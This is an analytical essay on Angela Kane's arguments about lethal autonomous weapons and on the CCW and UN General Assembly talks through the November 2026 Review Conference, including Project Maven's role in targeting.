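In November 2017, France and Germany proposed as a compromise that the CCW agree in 2018 on a political declaration and a code of conduct, neither of them legally binding. The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported the idea. Some supporters of a ban could accept a declaration as an interim step if it soon led to binding rules, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons concludes its work for 2017* (2017). The United States would not support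 even a political agreement at that stage.

France and Germany argued that a ban was premature because the weapons did not yet exist. Several non-aligned countries answered with the example of blinding lasers, which the CCW's parties prohibited in 1995 before anyone had fully developed them. Kane reported that critics saw the argument as "hollow". The critics were right that states can ban a weapon before it exists.

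The laser precedent does not show that a ban on autonomous weapons would be as easy to agree. The laser protocol covers one kind of weapon, designed to cause permanent blindness, whereas autonomy comes in degrees and may be present in only some of a weapon's functions. The parties also accepted the laser ban by consensus, but powerful states said they saw military advantages in autonomy.

Kane's claim in her essay that the weapons did not exist was also doubtful, though at least sixteen states, including several supporters of a ban, had said the same in 2016. PassBlue illustrated the essay with a picture of a radar-hunting drone that, according to the caption, "can operate autonomously". The anti-tank shell would also meet the Red Cross definition. Opponents of a ban named existing examples too. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.'s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons*,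 for instance, cited the Brimstone anti-armour missile.

If such weapons count as LAWS, France and Germany were wrong about the facts. But a ban on them would not be pre-emptive, and the ban on blinding lasers would be a poor precedent, because armed forces would have to give up equipment they already relied on. The laser precedent works best for a narrower ban on weapons that nobody has fielded yet, such as machines that hunt for individual people in a city.

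### Her remedies and forecast

Most of Kane's remedies aimed to improve the discussion. She wanted states to accept the scientists' offer of technical advice, which as far as she knew nobody had taken up, and to hold meetings that brought together AI researchers, academics, industry and the military. Russell had addressed the 2015 meeting, and a speaker from the AI company DeepMind had told the November 2017 meeting that his company supported a ban, but delegations did not get regular advice between meetings.

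She also proposed funding for states that had no mission in Geneva or too few staff there. This was practical, since the CCW already had a sponsorship programme, and the fall in attendance made it timely. She recommended bringing back the friends of the chair and choosing Gill's successor carefully. She thought military experts should take part because armed forces were among the largest funders and users of AI. Her claim that a treaty "would ensure the prevention of large-scale manufacturing" was too strong, since a state that refused to join could go on producing the weapons.

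Kane also wanted to explain the subject better to the public, beginning with its name. She thought "killer robots" unfairly linked useful machines with the *Terminator* films. She suggested "fully autonomous weapons", which campaigners already used, or "Fully Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" (FLAWS). She proposed FLAWS because some people objected that the acronym LAWS made the weapons sound legitimate.

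FLAWS is no more neutral than "killer robots", though, and the word "fully" lets a government set the standard for autonomy so high that no real weapon meets it. Kane noted that a House of Lords committee had just criticised Britain's futuristic definition as "clearly out of step" with those of other countries. The lurid name "killer robots" had also been useful. In a video message to the 2015 meeting, she had credited the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with a "critical role" in drawing international attention to the weapons. Still, her objection to the name fit a principle that the GGE adopted in August 2018, that policy should not treat these technologies as if they were human.

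None of these remedies would have changed the consensus rule. Kane thought the parties might extend the GGE's work or sharpen its mandate in November 2018, but she called a negotiating mandate "very unlikely". Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed one that August, but the group recommended only ten more days of talks for 2019.

Kane reasoned that the objectors would also refuse to move the subject to the General Assembly because they would lose control of it. But they had no veto there, so the move also depended on whether the majority would accept a treaty without the main military powers.

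## 2019 to 2026: her later views on military AI and what became of the talks

### The 2020 talk

In October 2020 Kane spoke about military AI at a seminar on AI and peace held by the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute. She thought the Geneva talks were useful but did not adequately address the loss of human control over weapons, according to VCDNP's *Angela Kane on AI* (2020). Some governments were developing weapons with AI and did not want rules for them.

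The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had by then produced eleven guiding principles, ten in 2018 and one more in 2019. They affirm that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Kane pointed out that the principles were only meant to guide the discussions. A government could accept all eleven and still field an autonomous weapon. In the talk, she raised the question of whether a machine could be responsible for a violation of IHL. The principles rule this out by stating that accountability cannot pass to machines, but they do not settle whether a manufacturer should share it.

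Kane also stressed that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges states to review new weapons. As treaty law, this binds only the protocol's parties, which do not include the United States or Israel, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Because a review takes place before anyone uses the weapon, it cannot establish whether a particular attack will be proportionate, and a later software update may change what the lawyers examined.

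As evidence of public feeling, she said that 61 per cent of adults in 26 countries opposed LAWS because the weapons cross a moral line. The figure appears to come from a 2018 Ipsos poll, in which 61 per cent was the total share opposed. About two thirds of those opponents, or roughly 40 per cent of all respondents, gave the moral reason.

### Drone pilots, hackers and peacekeepers

In the Goethe-Institut interview that followed, *We Need the Political Will*, Kane described a soldier thousands of kilometres away who sends a drone to attack a place that technology has helped identify. He cannot be sure it is the right target, and he may have had a bad day. "Though the drone is not emotional, the person controlling it is," she said.

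The drone in this example is remotely piloted, and her complaint is about its human operator. Taken alone, the example helps opponents of a ban, who say that machines do not panic or lose their temper. That August, Kane and Mayhew had conceded in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (2020) that robots "do not get tired or influenced by emotions or stress". If anger and poor information cause bad strikes, requiring a person to approve each one will not prevent them. The example better supports a demanding standard of human control that requires the operator to have enough time and information to refuse.

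It also supports her call for openness about civilian casualties. The United States had published figures under President Obama but had since become less transparent. IHL contains no general duty to publish casualty statistics, so Kane went too far in saying that this secrecy violated it. She was also wrong that no regulations cover the military use of drones, since IHL governs drone attacks as it does any others.

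Her warning about algorithms applies more directly to autonomy. She argued that whoever creates an algorithm has a bias, which often shows in the results. She said that a party to a war could even build in a bias deliberately, and she wanted more transparency about how programmers design these systems. But a system that learns from examples often gets its bias from them. Software trained to recognise fighters on footage from one region may mistake farmers with tools for armed men in another, and an inspector could read all of its code without noticing. Realistic testing would probably reveal more, but armed forces have good reason to keep the results from their enemies.

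Kane also feared that one side might mistake a cyberattack for the start of a nuclear war. She mentioned the previous year's attack on a Saudi refinery, which many people blamed on Iran without proof, and imagined the same attack on a store of nuclear weapons. She almost certainly meant the strike of September 2019. That strike shows how hard it can be to identify an attacker, but it was carried out with drones and missiles and was not a cyberattack. Kane and Mayhew made the argument better when they wrote that a government that finds intruders in its nuclear command systems during a crisis may fear losing the use of its weapons and fire them first. They wanted the nuclear powers to ban such intrusions, which would be dangerous even if nobody used AI.

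Her example of a good use was the drones that UN peacekeepers fly to monitor places that are dangerous or hard to reach. She recalled a massacre in the Congo in 2014, nine kilometres from peacekeepers who, she said, did not know about it because there were no roads. She thought the massacre had led the UN to start using drones, but the mission there had flown its first one in December 2013. The UN must ask permission for each use, and South Sudan had refused. These are surveillance aircraft under human control, so a treaty on LAWS would not affect them.

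### Can states without the weapons create a norm?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gave Kane hope. States without nuclear weapons had negotiated it despite resistance from those that had them. In October 2020 it needed three more ratifications to enter into force, and it did so the following January. She did not expect it to abolish nuclear weapons, but she thought it was strengthening the norm against possessing them. She saw the campaign against killer robots developing in a similar way. About thirty countries had objected to these weapons, and she thought that countries without them had a strong motive to object, since "they will probably be the victims of them".

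Such a treaty works indirectly. Its members give up the weapon and may refuse to buy it, help make it or let allies station it on their territory. They hope that governments outside the treaty will find the weapon harder to defend in public. So far, none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined or disarmed.

Kane raised this objection herself in June 2022 in *Is AI Upending Geopolitics?*, a Carnegie Council podcast with the ethicist Wendell Wallach. She suggested that states could take a treaty on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, or negotiate it outside the UN, as they had with the ban on anti-personnel mines. But she thought the countries that owned and sold the weapons would probably stay out, and she did not know how to solve that. A treaty might hold the moral high ground, she said, but "if it is not effective, there is no point in having it".

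Kane took some encouragement from the history of mines. She had been in charge of mine clearance in UN peacekeeping operations and remembered the United States defending mines as cheap and effective. She estimated that opinion had turned against them in perhaps 15 to 18 years, so nine or ten years of argument over autonomous weapons did not seem hopeless to her.

Mines are the better precedent, because many countries that had used them joined the ban. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. A norm that holds in peacetime may weaken when a government feels threatened, and Wallach made much the same point to Kane about Ukraine. Outsiders would also often struggle to prove that a government had broken a rule on autonomous weapons, and so to shame it. A buried mine is plain evidence of a violation, but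 two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for a person to approve the target.

A treaty without the major powers could still bind smaller producers and many potential buyers. Kane was right to mention buyers as well as sellers, since the market would shrink if many countries refused to import the weapons. That would be a modest gain, but it would do little to restrain the armed forces most likely to use the weapons first.

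She was less hopeful about agreement among the powers themselves. Kane and Mayhew noted that Washington and Moscow had kept negotiating on nuclear arms through the Cold War because their leaders remembered the Cuban missile crisis. By 2020, disputes over other issues had damaged arms control between them. Supporters and opponents of a ban on LAWS had also moved further apart during the talks. Twenty-nine countries and the Non-Aligned Movement favoured a ban, while 12 countries opposed any treaty. In the 2022 podcast, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Kane said that the goodwill to cooperate had "largely evaporated".

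### The talks after 2018

Kane correctly predicted that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would not agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2018. They instead gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) seven more days of talks in 2019. At the Review Conference in December 2021, they agreed to only another ten days. In November 2023 they went a little further and asked the group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report by the next Review Conference in 2026.

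In the podcast Kane said that states were further from outlawing the weapons than they had been nine years earlier. She dated the change to 2016, when military and commercial interest in the weapons grew and the parties replaced the informal meetings with the GGE. From then on, a single objection to a word could hold up a report, and she called the consensus rule "insurmountable". In the Goethe-Institut interview she had described the GGE as smaller than the earlier meetings. Somewhat fewer states did attend, but it was open to every party.

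She had expected the objectors to keep the subject out of the General Assembly, but they could not. In December 2023, after the First Committee's vote, the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. That resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to all UN members, including those outside the CCW, but had no power to negotiate a treaty. The Assembly's 2025 resolution left the work with the CCW, and support had barely changed by October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

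The majority therefore had the votes to start negotiations elsewhere but did not use them. Many of these governments may have shared Kane's doubt about a treaty without the main military powers. Voting for a resolution is also much easier for a government than giving up a weapon it may want.

The GGE finished its work on 5 September 2026 with an agreed text that defined LAWS, as AFP reported in Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). AFP wrote that 128 countries had agreed to it. The CCW has 128 parties, so this probably means that nobody objected, not that 128 delegations were present. The definition was progress, since Kane had complained in 2022 that states still had none, but an expert group's text is not binding. Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, called the report heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia.

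Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a treaty. Most states present supported a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted it within a year. Midway through the week there were 98 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

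By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, the key parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the phrase from 2023. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework. During the night the supporters reduced this to a protocol, then to an instrument that they would presume to be a protocol, and finally to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised agreement to any negotiations.

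In the end, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This goes slightly beyond the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the instrument need not be binding, and any party can still block it.

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, blamed the pace of diplomacy, telling the Associated Press that "diplomats are very slow." Kane had made the same complaint in 2020, when she said that technology had long overtaken the effort to regulate it. In the podcast, she recalled spending about two years chairing a group that wrote rules for the UN's website, only for the rules to be out of date by the time the group finished.

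Slowness is only part of the explanation. The delegates in Geneva got through several drafts in one night, and every concession came from the side that wanted a treaty. Support for negotiating new law had roughly tripled from about 32 states in May 2018, but negotiations had not begun. This strengthens what Kane said in 2018 about the consensus rule and weakens what she said about the chair and the delegates' lack of expertise. More time will help only if Russia and the United States change their positions.

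Kane had also hoped in 2022 that the Secretary-General would use his freedom to bring AI to the General Assembly and find out what states wanted. She meant AI in general, but LAWS are a fair test of the idea. António Guterres repeatedly called for a treaty on them, which kept the subject prominent but did not persuade the states that objected.

### Project Maven and human control

By 2022 Kane was worried about much more than autonomous weapons. That April she and Wallach wrote a TechCrunch op-ed, announced in Carnegie Council's *Artificial intelligence is already upending geopolitics* (2022), about AI's effect on international politics as a whole. They wrote that AI was "already threatening the foundations of global peace and security", according to an extract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. In the podcast she added that AI could speed up armed conflict and loosen control over the means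 of war.

Project Maven, an American military programme, is a good test of these fears. In 2020 Kane told the Goethe-Institut that Google had objected to developing this "face recognition project" and cancelled it, and that another company immediately stepped in. She concluded that nothing would change without regulation. Maven's original task was to pick out objects such as vehicles and people in drone footage, not to recognise faces. Google's employees protested in 2018, and the company then chose not to renew its contract. But Kane was right that the programme continued with other contractors, which included the data company Palantir.

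In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so each decision may have taken longer. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

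Maven helps people choose targets and does not attack on its own. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose AI model Maven reportedly used, said in June that a human makes the final decision. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention would therefore not cover Maven. An officer who uses it is in much the same position as Kane's drone operator, who relies on technology to identify the target and cannot be sure it is right. If the press reports about Minab are correct, requiring human approval would protect civilians only if the person had time to check the machine's suggestion and could realistically reject it.

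The same weakness affects what American and Chinese leaders said in November 2026. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without a text, neither government can hold the other to a particular meaning of "involved". The word covers both an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds and a commander who launches a weapon that later finds its own targets.
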